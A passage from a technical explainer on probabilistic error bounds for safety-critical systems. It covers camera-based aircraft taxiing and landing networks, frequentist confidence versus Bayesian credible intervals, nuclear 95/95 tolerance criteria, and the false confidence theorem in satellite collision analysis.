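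The Bayesian model can also predict about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. The team chose this span based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the side of the runway after crossing the 2 m limit. A Kalman filter, the traditional tool for tracking a moving object, does a similar job. But in its usual form it assumes that sensor errors are Gaussian with mean zero and constant spread, whereas the Bayesian model lets the uncertainty vary from image to image.

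The team checked its 30% rule against the aircraft's true position. It did the same for the camera network's own estimate, counting an estimate of 2 m or more as a predicted violation. Sensitivity is the share of safe moments that each method classified as safe, and specificity is the share of actual violations that it classified as violations.

| Camera network trained on | Tested on | Camera network: sensitivity | Camera network: specificity | Bayesian model: sensitivity | Bayesian model: specificity |
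|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

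In the fourth row (overcast skies at 12:15), the camera network's estimate was below 2 m in 99% of the moments when the aircraft was actually beyond 2 m. The team suspected that the estimates were biased. The Bayesian model detected nearly all of these violations, but also raised false alarms in a fifth of the safe moments.

The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian model because its threshold is more cautious. With a centred Gaussian error and a σ of 0.6 m, the violation probability reaches 30% when the estimate is about 1.7 m, so the 30% rule would raise the alarm earlier than the 2 m rule even if both used the same information. This can hardly explain a jump from 0.01 to 0.99, but it may explain part of the smaller gains. The scores in the table also depend only on yes-or-no verdicts. A model that gave a violation a 31% probability would score the same as one that gave it 99%, so these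 results do little to confirm that the 95% is accurate.

Another problem with the 30% threshold is that a prediction containing no information about the aircraft's position could pass the test for safe taxiing. The Bayesian model returns a uniform distribution when the observations are unlike anything in its data, which the study counts as an advantage because it accurately represents the lack of information. If "uniform" means equal probability for each of the nine cells, the two cells outside the limit receive 2/9, or 22%, which is below the threshold. Cells of equal width, or a separate rule for flagged images, would avoid this.

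A violation of the 2 m offset limit does not necessarily lead to an accident, because emergency braking can still stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* gives an example safety target of at most one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. If braking failed to prevent a departure after one in every 100 violations (an invented figure), the target would allow one violation per 10,000 taxi operations.

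### Other ways to connect the error to the outcome

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for the same task. It reduces the camera network's outputs to a few discrete states, treats the taxiing aircraft as a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on the present one), and calculates the probability that the aircraft ever reaches an error state. Reaching an error state is the complement of the mission event. *SAVER* (2024) uses sampling instead. The simulated aircraft starts 5 m off the centreline and must be within 1 m of it after 100 m of taxiing, with a probability of at least 0.9. The method needs 381 samples and no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, the randomness in these runs is Gaussian noise added to the pixels, so the result applies to noisy images of one runway, not to fog.

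Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the error bound as an assumption in a safety proof. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Before the mission, engineers prove that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions hold, one of them being that the true and reported distances to an obstacle differ by at most ε. During the mission, monitors estimate the probability that each assumption holds. The vehicle is safe whenever all the assumptions hold, so the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability of safety.

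One can't multiply the separate probabilities, because murky water may break several assumptions at once. As a crude bound, if two assumptions each hold with probability 0.99, both hold with probability at least 0.98, even if they are dependent. This lower bound can be far too pessimistic, since a broken assumption often does no harm. Ruchkin and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring assumptions that don't matter at the moment, such as the accuracy of the obstacle distance when no obstacle has been detected. Their position paper reports no measurements of how well the monitors perform.

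### Landing by camera

Work on aircraft landing goes further in attaching distributions to a network's output. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in an image taken during the approach. A second program uses these corners and the runway's known dimensions to calculate the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation.

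Instead of adding a separate error model, they had the network return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each corner coordinate. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate with true value y is, up to a constant,

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ

The first term is large when the error is large and σ is small, and the second is large when σ is larger than necessary. Over many similar images, the sum is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to return a wide distribution for the kinds of images it tends to get wrong.

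The team used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from the public LARD collection. Three versions of their network had mean errors of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 pixels. They examined the predicted uncertainty for the simplest version, whose typical σ was about one pixel. The stated distributions matched the observed errors well but were slightly too narrow, and the team suggested widening every σ by about 20% for safety-critical use. This adjustment has little effect near the centre of the distribution but a large effect in the tails. If the true spread is 20% larger than stated, a violation probability stated as one in 100,000 is actually about one in 4,300, even with perfectly Gaussian errors.

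Unlike with the Gaussian process, nothing makes a σ learned this way grow for unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues warn that the network may predict a small σ for such images even when its error is large. They therefore added a check borrowed from satellite navigation, where receivers compare redundant signals to find a faulty one. Four corners give eight coordinates, two more than the six needed to determine a pose. The program finds the pose that fits best, calculates where the corners should appear, divides each coordinate's discrepancy by its σ, and adds up the squares. If the errors are Gaussian with the stated σ's, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and it exceeds a threshold t with probability exp(−t/2). A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 gives a threshold of 23.

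In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No possible pose fits such a runway, so the discrepancies were large. The team then shifted the far corners by the same distance in all the validation images, and the resulting sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. The check is weaker when the corners' errors are correlated. If all four corners shift as they would if the aircraft had actually moved, some pose fits perfectly and the check misses the fault.

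Overstating σ is cautious when an engineer calculates the probability of meeting a bound, but risky in the consistency check. There, a larger σ makes every discrepancy look less significant, so the check misses more faults.

### From pixels to a bound in metres

A pilot needs error limits in metres and degrees, so uncertainty about image points must be converted into uncertainty about the pose. An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of doing this. The fastest treats the geometry as linear near the best estimate, and it produced overconfident results in some situations. Combining successive images with a Kalman filter made the pose distributions 50% sharper without worsening their average calibration.

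Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, then ran the bound calculation in reverse. They fixed the acceptable risk and solved for the bound, which aviation engineers call a protection level. If it is larger than the error that the landing can tolerate, the pilot or autopilot must use other instruments. For each direction j, the protection level is

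PL = kσ_j + gλ

The first term is the Gaussian calculation from the previous section. With a total risk of 10⁻⁵, half of it reserved for ordinary noise, k is 4.56. The second term covers a fault that the consistency check misses. λ is the largest fault, measured by the discrepancy it creates, that can still escape the check with a specified probability, and g converts λ into metres for the most harmful kind of fault. Bruvik and colleagues assumed that each corner is faulty with probability 10⁻⁴, so one of the four is faulty about four times in 10,000. The other half of the risk budget then allows the check to miss 1.25% of these faults.

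The simulated runway is 50 m wide and 3 km long, with corner errors of one pixel. At a distance of 2 km, the protection level was more than 700 m along the runway and between 24 and 52 m sideways and vertically. Half the runway's width is 25 m, so a sideways bound this large barely establishes that the aircraft is lined up with the pavement. When other instruments supplied the orientation, the bounds fell to under 140 m along the runway, about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically. At 1 km, increasing the number of reference points from four to 30 also reduced the bound along the runway, from over 400 m to under 26 m.

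The fault probability of 10⁻⁴ is a placeholder, because networks that find runway corners lack the years of failure records that satellite operators have for their signals. The assumption matters because, with four corners and an unknown orientation, the method can only cover faults in one corner at a time. At 10⁻⁴, two independent faults coincide about six times in 100 million, which is negligible. At 1.3 in 1,000, they coincide about once in 100,000, which alone uses up the entire risk budget. Faults may also not be independent. The misplaced far end of the runway moved two corners at once, so the four-corner protection level does not cover it, although the consistency check detected it. Bruvik and colleagues plan to estimate the fault rate from the network's actual failures and to test the method on the LARD images.

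## How does this probability differ from a frequentist confidence statement?

The statement that a network meets its bound "with 95% confidence" can mean two things. If the figure is a credible probability, there is a 95% probability that this network meets the bound, given the test results and the model's assumptions. If it is a confidence level, the method used to produce the statement gives true statements 95% of the time. The taxiing studies calculate a credible probability and call it confidence. The two numbers are sometimes identical, so the confusion can go unnoticed.

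### Neyman's definition

The frequentist definition comes from Jerzy Neyman. His *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937) distinguishes random variables, whose values depend on the result of an experiment, from unknown constants. For example, the average income of London's permanent residents in 1935 was a fixed number, so for Neyman the probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either zero or one, depending on the actual income.

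A network's average error over a given set of conditions is a constant in the same sense. Call it θ. The sample of test images varies, and so do any limits that an engineer calculates from it. Neyman therefore looked for two formulas, L and U, that turn a sample E into a lower and an upper limit such that

P(L(E) ≤ θ ≤ U(E) | θ) = α

for every possible value of θ and of any other unknown parameters. The number α is the confidence level (Neyman's term was "confidence coefficient"), and the range from L to U is the confidence interval. The statistician takes a sample, calculates the limits and states that θ lies between them. If α is 0.99, about 99% of such statements will be true in the long run. They needn't all concern the same quantity. Neyman imagined a statistician working through a thousand different problems and being right in about 99% of them.

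The 99% describes the method before anyone has seen the sample. Neyman said that if the limits turn out to be 1 and 2, θ obviously doesn't have a 99% probability of lying between them. He compared the statistician to the owner of a roulette bank, who knows how often the bank will win. Seeing where the ball has stopped doesn't help the owner guess how the gamblers have bet.

One of his examples shows how little the confidence level may reflect a particular sample. Two readings are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and an unknown θ. If the readings are 1 and 9, a 95% interval for θ based on their sum runs from 5.6 to 44.7, and one based on the larger reading runs from 9 to 40.2. Both methods produce intervals that contain θ 95% of the time. But θ cannot be less than 9 when one of the readings is 9, so the values below 9 in the first interval are impossible. A Bayesian analysis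 would give those values zero probability under any prior, because it conditions on the readings.

### Four statements from ten errors

The engineer in the earlier example has ten independent Gaussian test errors with an average of zero and a sample standard deviation s of 0.5 m. She can make four kinds of statement from these errors, each at the 95% level.

| Statement | What lies within the limits | Half-width | Held fixed | Treated as random |
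|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | The mean error | 0.72s = 0.36 m | True mean and spread | The ten errors |
| Prediction interval | The next error | 2.37s = 1.19 m | True mean and spread | The ten errors and the next one |
| Tolerance interval | At least 95% of all errors | 3.38s = 1.69 m | True mean and spread | The ten errors |
| Credible interval | Any of these, as she chooses | Depends on the prior | The ten errors, the prior and the model | The mean, the spread and the next error |

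The confidence interval is narrow because it concerns only the mean. If the true spread is 0.5 m and the true mean is zero, about half of individual errors lie more than 0.36 m from zero.

The prediction interval concerns the single-input event. Its 95% is an average over repetitions, each with ten new test errors, an interval calculated from them and a new error to predict. Some samples have a small s and give an interval that is too narrow, while others give one that is too wide. In about a third of samples, the interval contains fewer than 95% of all errors. This matters to an engineer who calculates one interval and applies it to thousands of images, because the proportion of errors it contains depends on the one sample she drew.

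A tolerance interval concerns the share event. It is wide enough that only 5% of samples would give an interval containing less than 95% of the errors. Engineers write this as 95/95, where one number is the share of errors and the other is the confidence level.

With a bound of 1.5 m, whether the network passes depends on which interval the engineer uses. The prediction interval fits inside the bound, but the tolerance interval would fit only if she lowered its confidence level to just under 90%. The Student t calculation gives a 98.1% probability that the next error is within 1.5 m. These figures are consistent because she can be nearly sure about one more image and still have considerable doubt about whether 95% of all images meet the bound.

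### "The probability represents confidence"

Asaadi and colleagues write that because the predicted distribution in the first taxiing study comes from a Bayesian update, the error bounds represent a credible interval and "the probability represents *confidence*".

This is a correct description of the calculation. It also fits the way safety engineers talk, since the study defines assurance as justified confidence that a system has the properties it should. The follow-up by Asaadi and colleagues adds that credible intervals formalize the "intuitive, subjective notion of confidence" in safety arguments. A credible probability has the form that such an argument needs because it can refer to the image now in front of the camera, whereas a confidence level refers to a method.

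But the sentence leaves out that the probability depends on the prior and the model. A different covariance function, for example, could give a different probability from the same images. The Bayesian calculation doesn't guarantee that events given a probability of 95% happen 95% of the time, so a regulator who takes "95% confidence" in Neyman's sense would be assuming a property that nobody has established.

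Elsewhere, Asaadi and colleagues add the condition that the Gaussian process must itself be shown to be accurate. Their evidence for its accuracy is the share of actual errors that fall within one and two predicted standard deviations. This evidence is frequentist because it measures how often the stated ranges contained the true value. The justification in "justified confidence" therefore has to come partly from outside the Bayesian calculation.

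In a footnote to the follow-up, Asaadi and colleagues say that their measure of confidence can only be 0 or 1 when the property is itself a statement about a probability. This follows if the model supplies a single definite probability. For example, if the calculated probability of meeting the bound is 0.95, then "the probability is at least 0.9" is true according to the model, so the confidence is 1. But if the property is that at least 95% of images meet the bound, the actual share is unknown, and an engineer can be more or less sure that it is high enough. To express how sure she is, she has to treat the share as uncertain, with its own prior, or make a tolerance statement.

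### Fifty-nine tests without a violation

The share is easier to study if one counts violations and ignores the sizes of the errors. Suppose the engineer tests the network on 59 images drawn independently from its operating conditions and none violates the bound. If the network violated the bound on 5% of images, the probability of 59 clean results would be 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, and at higher violation rates it would be lower still. She can therefore claim at 95% confidence that at least 95% of images meet the bound. Fifty-eight tests would fall just short, since 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051. This zero-failure rule needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. For a required share q and a confidence level C, the number of clean tests must be at least

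n = ln(1 − C)/ln(q)

At 95% confidence, this is 299 tests for a share of 99%, 2,995 for 99.9% and 29,956 for 99.99%, or roughly three divided by the allowed violation rate.

For a credible probability, the engineer also needs a prior for the violation rate p. If she considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible before testing, then after 59 clean tests her probability for the share event, that p is at most 0.05, is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.954. Her probability for the single-input event, that the next image meets the bound, is the average of 1 − p over her updated beliefs, which is 60/61 = 0.984.

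The credible probability of 0.954 is close to the 95% confidence level because the uniform prior acts like one extra clean test, which raises the exponent from 59 to 60. To match 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ exactly, the prior density would have to be proportional to 1/(1 − p), which puts nearly all its weight close to a violation rate of 100%.

With a more informative prior, the probability and the confidence level can differ widely. The engineer in the first section gave a 20% probability to her worst account of the network, in which one image in 20 violates the bound. If she now runs 59 new tests and finds no violations, that probability drops to 1.3%. Her probability that at least 99% of images meet the bound is therefore 98.7%. From the tests alone, she can make the same claim at a confidence level of only 1 − 0.99⁵⁹, or 45%. The difference comes from her prior, which started at 80% for this claim and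 assigned no probability to violation rates between one in 1,000 and one in 20.

A confidence level also doesn't give the share of clean test results that come from good networks. Suppose developers submit 1,000 networks for the 59-image test, of which 900 violate the bound on 6% of images and 100 violate it on 0.1%. About 23 of the bad networks and 94 of the good ones will have no violations, so a fifth of the clean results belong to networks that fail the 95% requirement. Neyman's guarantee still holds, because it covers all 1,000 statements together, including the higher limits on p that the engineers would calculate for networks with violations. It doesn't cover the clean results alone. Calculating the one-fifth figure requires a prior, which here is the proportion of submitted networks that are bad.

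### The 95/95 criterion in nuclear safety

Nuclear safety analysis uses the same kind of tolerance statement. When a pipe breaks and a reactor loses coolant, the metal cladding around its fuel heats up. US rules limit the calculated cladding temperature in such an accident to 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. Until the late 1980s, operators had to calculate this temperature with methods that research had found to be highly conservative. *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accompanied a rule change that allowed realistic calculations instead. Operators who used them had to quantify the uncertainty and show a "high probability" of staying within the limits.

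The conference paper *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* notes that the guide proposes 95% as a sufficient probability. In *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, Joucla and Probst (2006) describe the resulting requirement for a large loss of coolant, which is that the 95th percentile of the calculated quantity, estimated with a high degree of confidence, must not exceed the limit. If the confidence level is also 95%, this is the 95/95 criterion. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), an engineer at Spain's nuclear regulator, takes 95/95 as the standard tolerance level in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, a book published by the regulator.

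Analysts draw the uncertain inputs at random from assumed distributions, run the simulation 59 times and take the highest temperature. This maximum lies below the 95th percentile only if all 59 temperatures do, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The maximum is therefore a 95/95 upper limit, however the temperatures are distributed. Mendizábal Sanz compares it with two alternatives that meet the same criterion, the second-highest of 93 runs and the third-highest of 124. On average, the three limits lie above 98.3%, 97.9% and 97.6% of possible results. Using fewer runs thus tends to give a more cautious limit, which a regulator may welcome.

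Joucla and Probst attribute the uncertainty in the results mainly to lack of knowledge about the inputs. To that extent, the 95% share is a share of the input values that analysts consider plausible, and it is closer to a degree of belief than to a frequency of accidents. The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in the random draws, so a million runs would raise it to almost 100% but add no knowledge about the reactor. By contrast, when the network is tested on 59 images from real operation, extra tests do add knowledge, because they show how often the network violates its bound.

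### When the numbers agree

For independent Gaussian errors, the classical and Bayesian derivations in the Duke notes give exactly the same Student t prediction interval if the Bayesian uses the standard reference prior, whose density is proportional to 1/σ. The 95% predictive interval under this prior therefore contains the next error in exactly 95% of repetitions, whatever the true mean and spread are. A prior with this property is called a matching prior. The two approaches also agree on the tolerance interval. In the ten-error example, the same prior gives a 95% posterior probability that at least 95% of errors lie within 1.69 m.

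The two approaches also nearly agree in large samples if the model has a fixed number of parameters, its probabilities vary smoothly with them, and one setting of the parameters gives the true distribution of the data. The data then outweigh any prior that doesn't rule out values near the true ones, and 95% credible intervals have close to 95% coverage.

With an informative prior and few data, the coverage of a 95% credible interval can be very different from 95%. Suppose the engineer's prior for the network's bias is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 m, and her test average also has a standard error of 0.3 m. The Bayesian estimate of the bias is then half the test average, and the 95% credible interval extends 0.42 m to either side of it. The table shows how often such an interval would contain the true bias if she repeated the test many times.

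| True bias | Coverage of the 95% credible interval | Coverage with 25 times as many tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| 0.6 m | 78% | 94% |
| 0.9 m | 41% | 91% |

The coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over biases drawn from her prior. If her prior describes a real population of networks, her intervals will be correct 95% of the time across that population. But this network has only one bias, and if it is 0.9 m, three prior standard deviations from zero, most of her intervals will miss it.

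### One fixed function

A Gaussian process is an informative prior over whole functions, so the same problem can arise on a larger scale. Its 95% credible bands have the right coverage on average over functions drawn from the prior, but not necessarily for the network's particular pattern of errors. More data would eventually remove this discrepancy in a model with a fixed number of parameters, but it may not in a Gaussian process, which has no fixed number and always has finer detail left to learn.

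Hadji and Szabó (2021), in *Can We Trust Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification from Gaussian Process Priors*, estimated one fixed function from noisy observations using the squared exponential covariance function, as the taxiing study did. They set the covariance function's scale, as is usual, to the value that makes the observed data most probable. They then asked whether a credible set, a ball of functions around the Bayesian estimate, contains the true function. For a large and representative class of functions, the sets were overconfident and misleading.

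This happens because the functions in the analysis can contain fine detail that is practically absent under the squared exponential prior. If a function is written as a sum of waves, the waves' typical sizes under this prior shrink exponentially as frequency rises, but in the functions analyzed they can shrink much more slowly. As data accumulate, the credible sets shrink slightly faster than any method can learn the hardest of these functions, so the sets end up too small.

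Hadji and Szabó propose either enlarging the credible sets by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of data or adjusting the choice of scale by a logarithmic term. Both corrections work only under extra assumptions about the function. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because no method, Bayesian or frequentist, can give sets that are reliable for every function and also as small as possible at every degree of smoothness. Frequentist bounds for Gaussian processes, for instance, assume a limit on the function's complexity.

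The theory covers large amounts of noisy data, although simulations of regression and classification showed the same overconfidence in small samples. It applies only indirectly to the taxiing study, whose equations treat each observed error as exact. Hadji and Szabó explicitly distinguish their problem from predicting a computer model's output from noise-free runs, which is similar to the taxiing problem. Their sets also concern a whole function, whereas the engineer wants a probability for one image. Still, the result shows that a Bayesian calculation with plenty of data doesn't automatically give a trustworthy probability.

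### A decision about this system now

The Bayesian argument begins with the decision, which concerns one system with one test record. If a violation is 40 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the aircraft should stop when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. The 1.9% from the ten-error example can be compared directly with this threshold, but a 95/95 tolerance statement can't, because it doesn't give a probability for the next image. Bayesian methods can also use other relevant evidence, such as the records of similar networks.

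Bayesians also object that a confidence level depends on what the engineer would have done if the results had been different. Suppose two engineers each find one violation in 93 tests. One planned 93 tests and decided beforehand to accept at most one violation. If the true violation rate is 5%, her plan leads to a mistaken 95/95 claim 5% of the time, which 95% confidence allows. The other planned 59 tests, found one violation, and ran 34 more that were all clean. This procedure gives a network with the same violation rate two chances to pass and leads to a mistaken claim 7.5% of the time, so she can't claim 95% confidence. But the two networks performed identically, and with a uniform prior, both engineers get a credible probability of 95.2% that at least 95% of images meet the bound.

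A frequentist would reply that the second chance matters a great deal to a regulator. Developers who can extend a test whenever it goes badly will get more bad networks approved, and the 7.5% measures this. The regulator also has to decide whose prior to use. In the 59-test example, one prior gave a credible probability of 98.7% to a claim with 45% confidence, and a developer has an incentive to choose a favourable prior. Neyman objected that unknown parameters are generally constants, so a prior distribution for them has no meaning in his theory. He added that even when they vary at random, their distribution is usually unknown. A uniform prior doesn't solve this, because the resulting probabilities need not match any long-run frequency.

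Neyman still considered the rival theory legitimate. He compared theories of probability to Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, which are equally valid in themselves, and thought that choosing between theories in applications was a matter of taste, influenced by convenience and empirical facts. Harold Jeffreys, whose own theory allowed probabilities for unknown constants, communicated Neyman's paper for publication.

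The frequentist guarantee holds only if the data follow the assumed probability law. For the zero-failure rule, this means that the test images must be a random sample from operation. Fifty-nine failure-free results at noon give neither a confidence level nor a credible probability for fog, unless the engineer adds an assumption connecting the two conditions. Frequentists also stress a weakness of Bayesian probabilities known as the false confidence theorem: there are always some false statements to which a Bayesian analysis will nearly always give a high probability.

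The predictive probability is more useful for the aircraft's decision to stop or continue, provided that tests have shown its stated values to be close to observed frequencies. The aircraft must act on the current image, and a tolerance statement about all images is the same whether that image is foggy or clear. A regulator approving a network has good reason to ask for a tolerance statement with a test plan fixed in advance, because the statement doesn't depend on the developer's prior. If there is strong earlier evidence and testing is expensive, a credible probability may still be the better basis for approval. The developer should then publish the prior and calculate how often the method would approve a network that fails the requirement, for a range of possible violation rates.

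## Can a correctly computed probability still give false assurance?

An engineer can apply the Gaussian formula correctly and still get a probability of safety that rises as her information gets worse. Satellite operators face this problem when deciding whether to move a satellite to avoid another object. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, call it false confidence and argue that every probability used to express ignorance is susceptible to it. How much it matters for an error bound depends on whether the safe outcomes or the unsafe ones form a bounded set.

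### A close approach in orbit

Satellite operators call a predicted close approach between two orbiting objects a conjunction. They estimate both orbits from tracking data and project them forward to the moment of closest approach. The objects usually pass each other so fast that their relative path is nearly straight, so whether they collide depends only on their separation in the plane perpendicular to that path. They collide if their true separation in this plane is at most R, the sum of their radii.

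The tracking data give an estimated separation D, with a standard deviation S in each of the plane's two directions. (In reality the two standard deviations differ.) The standard method centres a two-dimensional Gaussian on the estimated relative position and calculates how much of it falls inside the circle of radius R. If R is 10 m and D is 50 m, the results are:

| Position uncertainty S | Collision probability |
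|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.21% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% |

At first, the collision probability rises with S because the Gaussian spreads far enough to reach the circle. It peaks when S is about D/√2, or 35 m. After that, the Gaussian spreads so thinly that less of it lies inside the circle. Aerospace engineers call this decline probability dilution. If the computed probability were the actual risk, an operator could cut that risk from 1.5% to 0.002% by using worse tracking data.

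Balch and colleagues point out that the decline would make sense if the motion itself were random. If two satellites are on a collision course and one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely, but poor tracking doesn't move either satellite.

For a given S, the collision probability is highest when D is zero, because a Gaussian is densest at its centre. The formula for a circular error bound, with R in place of b and S in place of σ, gives this maximum:

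P_max = 1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

At S/R = 10, the maximum computed collision probability is 1 − exp(−1/200), or 0.5%. The analyst will therefore report at least a 99.5% probability of safety, whatever the tracking data show and wherever the satellites are. Balch and colleagues note that position uncertainties are usually hundreds of metres, while satellites are metres across, so ratios above ten are typical.

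### How often an alarm detects a real collision course

Operators don't wait for a probability of 50% before they act. Balch and colleagues report that NASA's conjunction assessment group treated anything above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. To see how well this threshold works, suppose that two objects are heading for a direct hit and imagine repeating the tracking many times. The true separation is zero each time, but D varies because of measurement errors. When R is small compared with S, the density is nearly constant across the circle, and the collision probability is approximately

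P_c ≈ (R²/(2S²)) exp(−D²/(2S²))

The first factor is close to the maximum derived above. In a direct hit, the second factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because D²/(2S²) then has an exponential distribution. An alarm with threshold T therefore detects the collision course with probability

P_d ≈ 1 − 2TS²/R²

or zero if this expression is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, use the same approximation. For T = 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ it gives:

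| S/R | Highest possible collision probability | Share of direct hits detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.12% | 65% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 21% |
| Above 33.7 | Below 0.044% | 0 |

Balch and colleagues obtained the same rates by simulation for ratios of 10 and 20. Above a ratio of 33.7, the highest possible probability is below the threshold, so no tracking result could trigger the alarm. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, this happens when S exceeds about 170 m.

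Lowering the threshold improves detection, but the detection rate still depends on S. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,000 simulated predictions for a direct hit with S = 100 m and R = 10 m. In 2% of them, the collision probability was below 10⁻⁴, a common threshold for dismissing a conjunction. An operator who thought this threshold meant one chance in 10,000 of missing a collision would underestimate the risk by a factor of 200.

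For each of three NASA missions, Morris and colleagues averaged the detection rate over conjunctions from 2021 to 2024, with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ and a decision one day before closest approach. Assuming direct hits and an accurate model of the measurement errors, they found averages of 71% for Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and only 39% for the Fermi gamma-ray telescope.

### The false confidence theorem

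Balch and colleagues attribute the problem to additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. If the data are poor, an analyst has little reason to believe either "collision" or "no collision". But any probability she withholds from the first must go to the second.

Their theorem generalizes this. Let θ be the true value of an unknown quantity and X the data. The analysis turns X into a probability density for θ, and Bel_X(A) is the probability it assigns to the statement that θ lies in the set A. Suppose the density never rises to infinity. Then for any θ, and for any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

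P(Bel_X(A) ≥ 1 − α | θ) ≥ p

If α is 0.01 and p is 0.99, some false statement receives a probability of at least 99% in at least 99% of repeated data sets.

The proof uses a number η chosen so that the density's peak, whose height varies with the data, is at most η with probability at least p. Let B be a region around θ with volume α/η, and let A be everything outside B. Whenever the peak is at most η, the probability of B is at most its volume times η, which is α, so the probability of A is at least 1 − α. The statement that θ lies in A is false because B contains θ, but with probability at least p, the data lead to a density that assigns this statement a probability of at least 1 − α.

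For example, suppose an engineer's distribution for a network's bias is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 cm, whatever the data. Its peak density is just under 0.02 per centimetre, so any interval 2.5 cm wide has a probability of at most 5%. If the true bias is 30 cm, the statement "the bias is not between 28.75 and 31.25 cm" is false, but the engineer will assign it a probability of at least 95% for every possible data set.

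One can object that nobody would pick this interval without already knowing the true bias. Martin concedes in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* that the existence of such statements is in a sense "obvious", and that this is partly why statisticians largely haven't taken the theorem seriously. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) answer in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that a statement is true or false whether or not anyone knows which. The definition of a confidence method also refers to the unknown true value. Their logic is right, but it doesn't show that any of the affected statements matter. The satellite case is better evidence that some do, because operators choose to ask about "no collision" before they see any data.

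Martin also proves a narrower result that helps identify the affected statements. It applies to a Gaussian estimate with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible beforehand. If the true value lies on the edge of a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), the probability assigned to everything outside the set tends to be too high. The exception is a half-space, which consists of all points on one side of a flat boundary. A one-sided statement such as "θ is at most b" is therefore safe, but "no collision" is affected because the collision positions form a disc. In Martin's example, the disc's radius is one standard deviation, and the false statement always gets a probability above 60%. The formula above gives the same minimum, since exp(−1/2) is about 0.61.

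*Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, a 2026 paper, explains the mechanism as an accumulation of small probabilities. "No collision" covers a huge number of possible separations. Poor data don't strongly support any of them but don't rule them out either, and their probabilities add up.

### Calibrated on average

A Bayesian can reply that her probabilities match long-run frequencies if the prior describes the real population of cases. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) attributes false confidence to a wrong prior. The standard collision calculation uses a flat prior over the plane of closest approach. Morris and colleagues object that if the plane is infinite, this prior makes the probability of a collision essentially zero before the data arrive.

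A flat prior over a limited area is more reasonable. Suppose the true relative positions are spread evenly over a square with 10 km sides, R is 10 m and S is 400 m. The collision circle covers about three millionths of the square, so about three conjunctions in a million are collisions. The reported collision probabilities also average about three in a million, as good calibration requires. But none of them can exceed 0.031%, which is below the alarm threshold of 0.044%, so the alarm misses every collision.

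Nobody has established how well the flat prior fits real conjunctions. Carpenter and colleagues describe a way to estimate a prior from past data, but when Morris and colleagues tried this kind of method with data from the Hubble Space Telescope, the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. Most recorded conjunctions are wide misses, so the shape of the distribution near zero depends heavily on the formula chosen to fit it. Morris and colleagues also compared accumulated collision probabilities with a model of debris density. The two agreed for the satellite NOAA 20, but the accumulated probability was much higher for ICESat-2. A flat prior that made collision probabilities too low would be expected to have the opposite effect, although the debris model may be wrong.

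### The validity criterion

Balch and colleagues propose a requirement from the work of Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. An analysis is valid if, for every false statement A and every α,

P(Bel_X(A) ≥ 1 − α | θ) ≤ α

A false statement can then receive a belief of 99% in at most 1% of data sets. By the false confidence theorem, no ordinary probability density can meet this limit for every statement, so Bel_X must break the additivity rule.

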